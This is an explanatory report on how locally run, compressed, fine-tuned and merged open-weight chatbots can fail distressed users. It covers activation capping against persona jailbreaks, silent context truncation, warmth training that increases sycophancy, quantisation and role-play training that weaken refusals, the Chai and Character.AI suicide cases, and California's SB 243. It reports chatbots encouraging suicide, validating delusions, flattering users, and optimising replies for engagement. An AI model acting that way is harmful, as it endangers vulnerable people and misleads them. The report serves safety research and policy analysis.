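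A good first reply doesn't rule out harmful behavior later in a long conversation. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tested Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, two models small enough to run on many home computers. In single replies, both showed empathy, trustworthiness and four other traits that a psychologist considered desirable in a clinician. Neither model showed inappropriate intimacy by default, but the researchers could produce it by changing the models' internal activations. They didn't test whether a long conversation could also produce it.

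### Harm without obvious drift

Some long conversations go wrong even though the model still sounds like a good assistant. *TherapyProbe* (Chandra, Navneet and Zhang, 2026) tested three open chatbots made for mental health support. When users asked about suicide directly, the chatbots gave suitable crisis resources 85% to 92% of the time, but all three failed in some conversations where a simulated user hinted at suicidal thoughts over several turns.

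In the most common failure, the chatbot kept replying with sympathy but never asked about suicide or suggested help. In one example, a user began by feeling down, later wrote that everyone would be better off without them, and by the twelfth turn saw no point in continuing. The chatbot answered that such feelings were painful, understandable or valid. Three mental health practitioners reviewed examples of this pattern and found them concerning, rating their severity 3.8 out of 5 on average.

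Chandra and colleagues used a search program that steered the simulated users towards failures, so their 67 failed conversation paths don't give a failure rate either. They also didn't measure the chatbots' activations. Still, many of these replies sound much like the trained assistant, so a method that only keeps a model close to that character may not prevent them.

### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues did test such a method. *Activation capping* leaves a model alone while it is close enough to the assistant and corrects it when its position falls too low. For each token, the software applies this formula at several layers:

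h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the list of activations, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position on the axis, and τ is the lowest position the cap allows.

Suppose the axis is v = (0.6, 0.8), as in the earlier example, and the floor τ is 4. Activations of (3, −1) have a position of 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1, which is 3 below the floor. The formula therefore adds 3 × v, or (1.8, 2.4), which changes the activations to (4.8, 1.4) and raises their position to 4. Activations of (5, 2.5) have a position of 5, so the formula leaves them unchanged.

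The researchers set the floor at about the assistant's average position. Capping worked best on 8 layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama, all in the later part of each model. They tested the method on 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks, which tell the model to play a character who would comply with a harmful request. Capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60%, though Anthropic's account gives the figure as roughly 50%. Scores did not fall on the four benchmarks, which covered following instructions, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence.

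Many of the attacks still worked with capping. Without it, they succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three models, so a 60% reduction leaves 26% to 35%. Lu and colleagues chose the capping settings using these same tests, so capping might do slightly worse on new ones.

The case studies are more relevant to vulnerable users. The researchers replayed each conversation with the same user messages and capping on. Qwen still offered emotional support but pointed the user towards other people, and it no longer encouraged the delusions. Llama recognised the suicidal thoughts as signs of serious distress. Because the users' messages were identical, the change in the replies is fairly good evidence that drift contributed to the failures. Lu and colleagues don't claim that the capped replies were the best possible, and they didn't measure how often capping helps in emotional conversations.

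Capping also doesn't have to end role-play. The capped Qwen still took the part of the broker, but it refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. The benchmarks did not cover fiction, so people who use a local model for stories might find it duller with capping.

### Who can use it

Capping requires access to the model's activations. Someone who runs a model locally has that access, so capping is rebuildable. Customers of a hosted model normally receive only text, so only the hosting company could cap it. Capping is therefore one of the few protections that a person at home could add but that is unavailable to a ChatGPT user.

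Few people at home will do this. The researchers' code page, safety-research's *The Assistant Axis*, has ready-made settings for Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, but using them requires writing Python. It has none for Gemma, the smallest of the three models. For any other model, someone would first have to compute a new axis by generating 330,000 answers, 1,200 for each of 275 characters. That person could then share the result with everyone who uses the model. A derivative trained for role-play might need its own axis, because the training may have moved the model's usual position.

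The popular local programs don't appear to offer capping. Debian's manual for *llama-server*, the part of llama.cpp that other programs connect to, describes a simpler tool, the *control vector*. It adds a fixed vector to the activations at every token, whether or not the model has drifted. In the example above, adding 3 × v would correct the first set of activations but push the second from 5 to 8, far past the assistant's average. Anthropic warns that constant steering like this can damage a model's abilities. Ollama and LM Studio rely on llama.cpp, so they probably can't cap activations either, unless their makers add the feature.

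A reminder is much easier to add. In *ContextEcho*, a single reminder largely restored the model's usual manner, while replacing the earlier conversation with a summary did not reliably do so. The tests involved coding, so it is unclear how well a reminder would work with a distressed user, but an app maker could insert one every few turns at almost no cost.

### When early messages drop out

A long local chat can also fail because the model no longer receives the start of the conversation. Every model has a *context window*, the most tokens it can take in at once. A longer window needs more memory, so local programs often set it well below what the model could handle. Ollama's *Context length* lists a default of about 4,000 tokens for computers with less than 24 GiB of graphics memory, which includes most home computers. The default is 32,000 with 24 to 48 GiB and 256,000 above that.

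Four thousand tokens is about 3,000 English words. If a user writes 50 words at a time and the model answers with 200, the window is full after about 12 exchanges. A system prompt and any reasoning the model writes before answering also take up part of the window.

Ollama gives no warning when this happens. According to FAUN.dev's *Silent Truncation*, a lesson in a course on Ollama, the program drops the oldest messages until the rest fit, and keeps system messages where it can. The whole conversation may still be on the user's screen, so the user has no reason to suspect that the model is no longer receiving all of it.

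The woman who had lost her job might tell a local model in her first message that her family would be better off without her. If she asks about a new home for her dog an hour later in the same chat, the model may no longer have that first message, which leaves it with no more to go on than if she had opened a new chat. People often mention the most serious thing early and then move on to practical matters, so the oldest messages can matter most.

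The system prompt can disappear too, depending on the program and its settings. By default, llama-server does not discard old text to make room for new text. If a user turns on context shift, it starts doing so, and it keeps zero tokens from the initial prompt unless the user changes a separate setting. A companion app that relies on its system prompt for safety instructions could then lose them partway through a long conversation.

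Losing old messages probably doesn't undo persona drift, since the latest messages seem to matter most and the user is still writing about the same subject. The model could lose the message that showed the user was in danger and still act as a devoted companion.

Users whose computers have enough memory can lengthen the context window with a slider in Ollama's app. App makers can also send the safety instructions again with every message, along with a short note of any serious disclosure, as in OpenAI's safety summaries. A 50-word note would take up less than 2% of even the smallest default window.

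## Training for warmth, compression and other changes made after download

Many people who run a model at home use a modified copy of the one its developer released. Someone has usually compressed it to fit a smaller machine, and may also have trained it further to write better stories or play a character. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) found about 2,700 derivatives of just four small models on Hugging Face. Most people who make such changes probably don't mean to weaken the safeguards, but they can do so by accident, and the usual tests may not reveal the damage.

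### Five models trained to be warmer

A companion app needs a friendly model, and fine-tuning is a fairly cheap way to get one. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether a friendlier tone alone makes a model less accurate. The three researchers work at the Oxford Internet Institute, and *Nature* published the study in April 2026. They proceeded as follows:

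1. They took 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared publicly, containing 3,667 answers.
2. GPT-4o rewrote each answer in a warmer style. The preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), reproduces its instructions, which were to keep every fact unchanged, validate the user's feelings and write as if to a trusted friend.
3. They fine-tuned five models on the new answers: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o.
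4. They put the same questions to the original and warm versions. The questions covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

The four open-weight models needed only two or three data-centre graphics cards for this training, which a small app maker could rent.

The original models got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the subject. Warmth training raised the error rate in all five models, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The increase was largest on medical questions, at 8.6 points. The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, but most of the averages in its results are lower.

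The researchers then added a sentence to each question, such as one in which the user sounded sad or gave a wrong answer. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

| What the user wrote | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question, with admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| The question, with sadness | 11.9 |
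| The question, with a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| The question, with a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

When the user was sad, the warm models made about one more mistake in every eight questions. Anger and happiness did not change the gap significantly. The Oxford Internet Institute's 2026 summary of the paper gives an example. Most models correctly deny that coughing can stop a heart attack, but a warm one replied that it can sometimes bring relief.

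To check whether fine-tuning itself had raised the warm models' error rates, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with the answers rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, so fine-tuning alone probably does not explain the increase. The warm models also gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in error rates only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

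The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and maths, except for Llama 3.1 8B, which lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. It is the smallest of the five models and the easiest to run on a laptop.

An app maker can cause some of the same harm without training the model. When the researchers put the warmth instructions in a system prompt instead, accuracy also tended to fall, though by less and not in every case.

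### Refusing a request and contradicting a belief

The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. A developer who tested only refusals and general ability would therefore have approved most of the warm models, even though they had become more likely to agree with a sad user who was wrong.

Refusing and disagreeing protect people in different situations. Suppose a man in a manic episode tells his AI companion that he no longer needs sleep or medication and is about to invest his savings in an idea that came to him as a revelation last night. He hasn't asked for anything a model would normally refuse. A reply that gently disputes his beliefs might help him, but warmth training seems to make such a reply less likely. Claude Opus 4.5 showed a similar gap in Anthropic's tests. It handled single messages with a clear risk far better than it corrected course after agreeing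 with a user.

The Oxford result may not apply to people in crisis, for two reasons. First, the questions had definite answers, and none came from a conversation about delusions or suicide. Ibrahim and colleagues do, however, report early evidence that warm models also agree too readily when people ask for personal advice. Second, the models may have kept refusing because the researchers sampled training data equally from six kinds of conversation, one of which was refusals, to preserve that behavior. Someone who trains a companion on romantic dialogue may include no refusals.

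Refusal tests also don't measure how well a model guides someone to human help. *DistressBench* (2026), from Scale AI, tested 25 models on 718 conversations with user messages written by clinicians. In 35.3% of the cases where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it still left out at least one step towards help that the clinicians wanted. In most of those conversations the model offered some route to a person, but in 5.5% it offered none.

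A model can be warm without agreeing with everything. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) analysed nearly 9,000 replies by GPT-5.6 to Reddit posts from people who wanted to vent or get advice. Telling the model to act as either a friend or a therapist made it more soothing. As a friend it endorsed the user's view of events more often, while as a therapist it did so less often and offered other ways of seeing the situation. Makers of companion apps will usually want the model to act as a friend, but a line in the prompt asking it to question the user as a therapist would might remove some of the excess agreement.

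Small models also seem to have these tendencies before anyone trains them for warmth. Zeng and colleagues could bring out premature reassurance and inappropriate intimacy in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b by changing the models' activations. Sycophancy, or flattering users and agreeing with them, was among the traits that increased most. Fine-tuning for warmth may strengthen the same tendencies, but the researchers didn't test that.

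### Compressed copies

Quantisation changes every weight slightly, and people who quantise a model normally check only whether it still gives good answers. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether this check is enough by comparing 45 compressed copies of six small models with less compressed versions of the same six. The figures below show the largest change in the share of harmful requests refused, as judged by a language model.

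| Compression method | Bits per weight | Copies tested | Largest change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp, four common formats | 4 to 8 | 22 | 2.7 |
| llama.cpp, Q3_K_S | 3 | 6 | 8.2 |
| llama.cpp, Q2_K | 2 | 6 | 16.4 |
| AWQ | 4 | 5 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ | 4 | 6 | 51.4 |

The llama.cpp formats with 4 bits or more, which people can run in Ollama or LM Studio, hardly changed the refusal rate, although Kadadekar still rejected one of the six 4-bit copies after further checks. AWQ and GPTQ, two other widely used methods, did much worse at the same number of bits. On another measure of refusal, 7 of their 11 copies lost between 12 and 68 points while the quality of their ordinary answers held steady or improved, so people who tried one of those copies would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

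Compression can also make a model refuse more. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, gave 400 jailbreak prompts to Llama 3.2 3B. The original complied with 45.0% of them and a 4-bit copy with 34.8%, but the copy also refused more harmless requests that were worded like jailbreaks. In a different test designed to weaken refusals, a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5 3B gave harmful answers to 24.2% of requests, up from 18.0% for the original. A third model showed no significant change in either test. The rates of the two affected models did not shift under llama.cpp's usual 4-bit format, which fits Kadadekar's results.

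Kaya traced the changes to the particular rounding errors in each copy. Random errors of the same size pushed the models in either direction, and their effects averaged out to almost nothing. The number of bits is therefore a poor guide to safety, and each compressed copy needs to be compared with its original.

At 8 bits the overall rates stayed the same, but for 3% to 10% of prompts, whether the answer was judged harmful still changed. A person in crisis could therefore get a different reply from the compressed copy than from the original, even though the average is unchanged.

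None of these tests used conversations about mental health. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (Twagirayezu and Mitra, 2026) came closest, with 19 medical conversations where the model might need to send someone to emergency care. When compressed to 4 bits, Qwen2.5 7B scored 27% lower on those 19 but only 3% lower on all 150 conversations. Llama 3.1 8B scored 23% lower overall but less than 3% lower on those 19. Nineteen conversations are too few to support any conclusion, especially as the models graded their own answers.

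*An Offline Mobile Conversational Agent for Mental Health Support* (2025) describes a mental health app that runs on a phone without a connection. Students talked to two compressed models, each with a billion weights, and rated both. Because both models were compressed, the ratings can't show what compression changed.

People who want a longer context window on the same machine can also compress the memory that holds the conversation. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) measured how often models refused requests after this compression. At 4 bits, overall refusal rates barely changed. At 2 bits, they fell from 72.8% to 13.4% for Gemma 2 9B and from 65.3% to 34.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. Someone who chose such an extreme setting so that a companion would remember more could lose much of the model's trained tendency to refuse, without changing its weights.

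Developers can avoid part of this problem by compressing a model themselves and testing the result, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. They could also publish crisis test scores for the common compressed formats, which would help people who download copies that others have compressed.

### Role-play training and merged models

Training a model to play characters can weaken its refusals. In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 95 versions of Llama 3 8B, each to play a different character. The original model refused 98.5% of harmful requests in a standard test, while the role-play versions refused 74.8% on average. Refusals fell further for more villainous characters, but the version trained to play Po, the cheerful hero of *Kung Fu Panda*, could also justify a harmful answer in the character's playful style.

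They then trained three models on ten characters, using both ordinary fine-tuning and their own method. The table shows the average share of harmful requests the models refused across three tests.

| Model | Original | After ordinary role-play training | After Zhao and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.1% | 73.0% | 87.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.3% | 81.3% | 92.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.1% | 91.4% | 95.2% |

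The method looks for training examples that would reduce the model's safety more than they would improve its resemblance to the character, and keeps the model's behaviour close to the original on those examples. Models trained this way played their characters about as well as those trained ordinarily, so people who publish role-play derivatives could preserve many of the original model's refusals without making the characters duller.

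These losses contrast with the Oxford study, where refusals survived. One possible reason is that Ibrahim and colleagues changed an assistant's tone, while Zhao and colleagues trained the model to play characters, such as those from films, who have no particular reason to refuse. The refusals in the Oxford training data may also have helped. Neither study tested how a role-play model answers a suicidal user, so they don't show whether role-play training explains Euryale's poor results.

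Even training on harmless or specialist material can weaken a model's refusals. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found this across 21 open-weight models, with little loss of general ability. The study searched many training settings for the most damaging result, so a hobbyist who trains a model once will often do less damage to its refusals than the study reports.

Many makers of role-play models also *merge* models, combining the weights of two or more, for instance by averaging them, in the hope of getting one model's prose and another's reasoning. A merge needs no training data, so it is quick and cheap, but it may also combine the original models' weaknesses. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists merging among the changes that can impair a model's safety. It notes that most research on how well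 safeguards withstand changes has focused on fine-tuning, so there is less evidence about how much a typical merge weakens them.

People can also deliberately remove a model's refusals. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 3,471 models modified this way on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies and 547 merges.

Even a careful user may struggle to find out which protections a derivative has lost. Its makers may have started from somebody else's derivative, merged it with a third model and then compressed the result. Each step can look harmless, and crisis test results for the original are weak evidence of how the final file will behave. The most useful check is to run the same test on both, including users who are sad and hold a false belief as well as users who ask for something harmful.

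### Training that resists later changes

Some researchers try to train safeguards into a model that later training will not remove. As of 2026 this doesn't work well. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights in steps, one after each small batch of examples. According to Casper and colleagues, the best methods have held for only several hundred steps of harmful training when outside researchers tested them. By comparison, the Oxford team's warmth training took a few hundred steps, judging from the amount of data and the batch size.

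Hossain and colleagues tested seven defences on three models. None withstood the full range of attacks while leaving the model useful. Some also made the model much less capable before any attack. One published version of Llama 3 8B with such a defence scored about 18% on a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with about 45% for the ordinary version.

The defences did better against a much weaker form of tampering, which used short training and very little harmful data. After Hossain and colleagues tuned one of the defences for this purpose, it cut the harmfulness score of a tampered Qwen3 8B from 0.56 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same defence only cut a Llama model's score from 0.56 to 0.41. These results may matter more for vulnerable users than the failures do, because a developer who builds a companion and overlooks a few bad examples in a large collection of stories is doing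 something closer to the weaker tampering. A defence that limits the harm from such mistakes would be worth having even if a determined attacker could defeat it by training for longer.

However, these tests measured only whether a model still refused harmful requests. A defence could preserve every refusal without preventing later training from making the model agree with a distressed person's false beliefs.

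### Why filtering the training data does little for tone

A different approach is to stop a model from learning dangerous things. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The models lacked much of that knowledge and were no worse at unrelated tasks. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject, far more than models protected by the earlier methods.

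Filtering training data works for specialist knowledge because that knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents. If those documents are missing, the model can't easily work out what they contained. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering fails for *propensities*, general tendencies such as being rude or trying to comply with harmful requests, because these need no precise knowledge. When two other research groups filtered out toxic and otherwise harmful text, their models sometimes became easier to attack after safety training. One explanation is that a model has to learn what harmful behaviour looks like in order to avoid it.

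Excessive agreement is a propensity too. A model needs no specialist knowledge to tell someone that they are right, that their family doesn't understand them or that it will always be there for them. It can learn to say these things from love letters, novels and friendly forum posts, and no developer could remove all of those from the training data. Removing text about suicide or delusions would probably make the problem worse, because the model would have fewer examples of the warning signs to learn from.

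Filtering might do more against detailed self-harm information, which is a kind of knowledge, but O'Brien and colleagues didn't test this. They found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the conversation. A search engine connected to a local model could supply it in the same way.

The Oxford training data show how hard it would be to filter for tone. A filter for dangerous content would have let nearly all the rewritten answers through, yet training on them made five models less accurate.

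Developers often train a model on pairs of answers, with one marked as better. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that such pairs can make a model more sycophantic even when their content seems neutral. The effect depended on which models had written the answers, so developers could not detect it by reading the answers. The researchers suggest taking both answers in a pair from models that are about equally sycophantic. They tested only models with 7 to 8 billion weights, and only on factual multiple-choice questions.

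Choosing data more carefully may still help. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Zehr, 2026) compared models before and after preference training, which many researchers blame for sycophancy. This training increased sycophancy in only four of nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. Much of the material associated with sycophancy was in the data that developers use earlier to teach a model to follow instructions. Zehr concludes that developers should select and improve data from the earliest stages. This advice is most useful to companies that train models from scratch, because developers of derivative models inherit those companies' choices.

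The maker of a derivative model can add better training examples, though. Ibrahim and colleagues at Oxford suggest using conversations in which someone disagrees warmly and honestly, as a skilled therapist would. They don't yet know whether this would keep a model both kind and accurate. It would at least be practical for a small companion app, since they changed how a model behaved with fewer than 4,000 rewritten answers.

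## Companion apps built on another party's model: Chai, Character.AI and California's law

In the Raine case, OpenAI trained the model, ran it and dealt with the user. Many companion apps are instead built by a small company that adapts a model someone else trained and offers it to the public. When a user comes to harm, at least two parties could therefore have done something to prevent it. Two early deaths, in Belgium and Florida, involved or allegedly involved chatbots of this kind.

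### Eliza and the Chai app

A Belgian father of two in his thirties died by suicide in 2023 after talking to a chatbot named Eliza for six weeks. The newspaper *La Libre*, which gave him the pseudonym Pierre, reported that he had become extremely anxious about climate change and withdrawn from his family. His widow showed the newspaper his chats and said he would still be alive without Eliza. According to The Markup's *In AI We Don't Trust* (2023), Eliza encouraged him when he expressed suicidal thoughts and promised they would live together in paradise. He had a history of psychological difficulties, so it is hard to tell how much the chatbot contributed.

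Eliza was the default character in Chai, an app from a Californian company with a handful of employees. Vice's *'He Would Still Be Here'* (2023) reports that Chai had built its model on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI. Anyone could download GPT-J and use it commercially, and none of the reporting suggests that EleutherAI had any part in the app.

GPT-J had no safety training for Chai to inherit, so all the protection had to come from Chai. The model only continues whatever text it receives, and EleutherAI never trained it to refuse requests or suggest a crisis line. *GPT-J 6B*, the model's download page on Hugging Face, warns against deploying it without fine-tuning, supervision or moderation, and recommends that a person check its output. The page mentions ChatGPT, so at least some of the text dates from late 2022 or after, and Chai may have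 started from an earlier version.

Chai had put its effort into keeping users talking. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe the company's method. They used a version of GPT-J with further training on novels, because training on ordinary dialogue had made its replies bland. A second, much smaller model then chose among the replies:

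1. The chat model writes four possible replies to the user's message.
2. The second model estimates how engaging each one is. It learned this from old chats, in which a reply counted as engaging if, for instance, the user went on to send at least two more messages.
3. The app shows the user the reply with the highest score.

In live tests, this made conversations up to 70% longer. The best version also raised the number of people still using the app after 30 days by about 30%.

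The researchers report no tests with users in distress, but the scoring is obviously flawed because it rewards any reply that prolongs the conversation. A declaration of love that brings ten more messages counts as a success, while a reply that persuades someone to stop typing and phone a friend counts as a failure because it ends the conversation. The paper appeared in the same month as the news of Pierre's death, and it is unclear whether the Eliza he talked to chose its replies this way.

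Irvine and colleagues also found that delaying replies by one second shortened conversations by 3%. A classifier that checks each answer before the user sees it also delays replies, so a company that judges its product by conversation length has a reason not to use one.

### What Chai could have done, and what it added

Chai ran the service and stored its users' chats, so it could have monitored them for signs of suicide risk even though the model's developer was absent. The second model was trained on 50 million partial conversations, labelled with how many messages the user sent afterwards and whether the user had asked for a different reply. Chai also publicly released the chats from its study in anonymised form.

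This mattered because GPT-J could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, or about 1,500 words. By the sixth week, the model would have received almost nothing Pierre had written in the first week unless Chai's software supplied it, so only the company was in a position to follow his decline.

The Belgian newspaper *De Standaard* tested the app after his death. *Chatbot convinces Belgian to commit suicide*, an English translation of its report posted on a forum, describes how reporters posed as a depressed person. The chatbot tried to cheer them up a few times but later encouraged suicide, and the app never suggested contacting a helpline. The app had a filter for sexual content, which users could switch off, so Chai already knew how to filter what passed between the model and its users.

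The reporters sent the company a screenshot. A few days later, co-founder Thomas Rialan replied with a screenshot of a new warning, similar to Claude's helpline banner, that appeared when a user mentioned suicide. It urged people with suicidal thoughts to seek help. But Chai had not done enough about the chatbot's replies. When Vice tested the updated app, the chatbot still gave very harmful information about suicide if asked directly.

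Rialan accepted that Chai was responsible. He told Vice it would be wrong to blame EleutherAI's model, because Chai had done all the work of making it more emotional, fun and engaging. His argument is fair about the model's emotional manner, but EleutherAI had published the model with no protections for distressed users. However, the model was a tool for developers, who had two years to add them.

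Two years after Pierre's death, outsiders still knew little about Chai's safeguards. In a letter released by the Office of Senator Padilla (2025), two US senators asked the company what safety measures it had introduced and when, and how many people worked on safety. They wrote partly because of the death of a 14-year-old boy.

### The allegations against Google in Florida

That boy was Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide in February 2024. For ten months he had used Character.AI, an app in which people talk to fictional characters, and he had become deeply attached to one based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, the company behind the app, along with its two founders and Google.

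Garcia's case against Google rested on the app's history. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had developed the conversational model LaMDA while working as engineers at Google. According to Garcia, Google refused to release LaMDA in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies, and the two men left to start their own company. Google later supplied that company with computing power. In August 2024, Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's model and rehired the founders.

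In May 2025 the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), let most of the claims proceed, including those against Google. In ruling on the defendants' request to dismiss the case, the judge had to assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations were true and decide only whether they could plausibly make the defendants liable. The judge did not examine the evidence or decide what Google had actually done.

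### The component argument, step by step

Garcia argued that Google had made a component of Character.AI, much as another firm might make the brakes for a car. Under the Florida rule the court applied, a component's maker can be liable in two ways. It is liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm. It can also be liable for a sound component if it took a substantial part in building it into a product that became defective as a result. The court concentrated on the second way, which takes four steps:

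1. *Google supplied a component.* Garcia alleged that Google had invented and first built the model underlying Character.AI, and had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app. The court accepted this as sufficient. It added that if she meant only that the company had used similar technology Google had made public, she would not have shown that Google supplied a component.
2. *Google took a substantial part in building it into the app.* Garcia alleged that Character.AI could not have existed as a product without Google's specialised chips and cloud services. The court contrasted this with an earlier case in which a company had designed car seats together with the carmaker, which was not enough.
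3. *Building it in made the app defective.* The alleged defect was that the model behaved so much like a person that users read too much into what it wrote. Google employees had raised this concern about such models.
4. *The defect caused Sewell's death.* Garcia alleged that it had led him to attach too much meaning to the character's messages.

Google denied the first two steps. It argued that the complaint did not identify any proprietary Google component in Character.AI, or any substantial role Google had played in putting one there. It said it was an investor and a supplier of services, and had neither made nor distributed the app.

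The second step is the weakest, because many companies need rented computers to run their products, and people don't usually think of renting out computers as helping to design those products. The court seems to have been persuaded by the combination of the chips, the alleged origin of the model and the close relationship between the companies.

The argument also depends on Character.AI being a product. The court treated it as one for claims about defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks and reporting tools, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions within it. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman calls this distinction illusory because nobody can discuss the app's defects without discussing what the app does.

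Garcia also argued that Google had knowingly helped Character Technologies do wrong. This claim requires actual knowledge of the wrong and substantial help with it. The court found that Google's internal warnings about LaMDA could plausibly show knowledge. It then distinguished the help Google gave from that in a case where the Supreme Court had rejected claims against Twitter over its use by terrorists. Google had allegedly tailored its services to Character Technologies, while Twitter had offered the terrorists the same service as everyone else.

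The case never went to trial. On 7 January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that the agreement covered Google and the founders as well as the company, and that the defendants also settled four other cases. The component theory therefore rests only on one trial judge's ruling on untested allegations, and other courts don't have to follow that ruling.

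Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Character.AI declared bankruptcy in October 2026. When an operator has no money, an injured family has more reason to sue the company that supplied its model, so other courts will probably have to consider whether suppliers are liable.

### Could it reach a developer that only publishes weights?

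Goldman worries that the ruling could make any developer strictly liable, meaning liable even if it wasn't careless, for whatever other companies build with its model. Developers might then stop letting others adapt their models. The fear of liability seems exaggerated for a developer like EleutherAI, which did nothing for Chai beyond putting a file online, though the ruling does not exclude it.

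The passage about public technology probably isn't a complete defence. The court compared Google's position with that of a drug company whose rivals had copied the wording of its label. A company that copies a published idea makes its own version of it, but Chai started from EleutherAI's actual weights. A court could easily call those weights a component, even though they were free and public.

The publisher's better defence is that it took no part in building the app. EleutherAI ran no servers for Chai and, as far as anyone has reported, did not help adapt the model, so the second kind of liability would fail. The claim of knowing help would probably fail too, because a file that anyone can download is more like Twitter's service than Google's. A developer that publishes weights and then helps a companion company fine-tune or host them would have a weaker defence.

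That leaves the first kind of liability, for a component that was itself defective, which applies even if its maker took no part in designing the final product. It is hard to call GPT-J defective for lacking crisis responses, because it was released for other developers to build on, with no promise that it was fit to talk to the public. Chai's training had also changed it substantially. A claim would be stronger against a developer that published a finished chat model, recommended it for companion apps and knew from its own tests that it responded badly to suicidal users.

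Even then, a file of weights can't contain age checks or reporting tools, whose absence the Florida court was willing to treat as a defect, because they are parts of an app. The publisher could be held responsible for how the model talks to users, but it would argue that a claim about what a model writes concerns expression.

The same reasoning gives developers a reason not to help operators add safeguards, since such help is a way of taking part in the product. A cautious lawyer might advise a developer to publish the model file and have no further involvement. Courts could avoid this by treating help with safety differently from help with making a character more engaging.

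### California's rules for operators

California requires certain protections in advance, whereas lawsuits settle who pays after a death. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) places the duty on operators, meaning anyone who offers a "companion chatbot platform" to people in California, regardless of who trained the model. Most of the duties have applied since January 2026.

California's law defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across several interactions. It exempts some video game characters, simple voice assistants, and bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. The law firm ZwillGen points out in *California Takes the Lead on AI 'Companion Chatbot' Regulation* (2025) that because the definition depends on what a system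 can do, it can cover a general chatbot whose maker never advertised it as a companion.

An operator has these duties:

- **Suicide protocol.** The operator must not let the chatbot talk to users unless it maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicidal thoughts, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish details of it online.
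- **Notices.** If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that it is AI. It must also warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.
- **Known minors.** The operator must tell them they are talking to AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions.
- **Reporting.** From July 2027, the operator must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals it issued, and describe its protocols. The report must not identify users.

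Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an order to stop it, legal fees, and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation.

Chai's 2023 warning would have partly met the referral requirement. But a protocol must also aim to prevent harmful content, and the answers Vice received suggest that Chai's would have failed that requirement.

A small operator can meet the main duties in SB 243 without human reviewers. It could cover most of them with a classifier, a helpline message and a timer, all of which it can rebuild itself. An operator that runs an open-weight model on its own servers therefore has no good excuse for leaving these protections out. But SB 243 does not require anyone to alert a relative or read a flagged chat, and a user who moves to such an operator from ChatGPT could still lose Trusted Contact and safety summaries.

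### Who counts as an operator when a model runs at home

SB 243 contains no exception for open-weight models and does not mention running a model locally. The answers below are readings of its text.

| Who | An operator? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Company that runs a companion app on servers | Yes | It makes the platform available, whoever trained the model |
| Maker of a companion app that runs on the user's device | Probably | The definition does not require a server |
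| Maker of a general program for running models | Unclear | The user chooses the model and the character |
| Developer that only publishes weights | Probably not | A file is not a platform on which someone can talk to a chatbot |
| Adult who runs a model alone | Almost certainly not | There is no separate user to protect |

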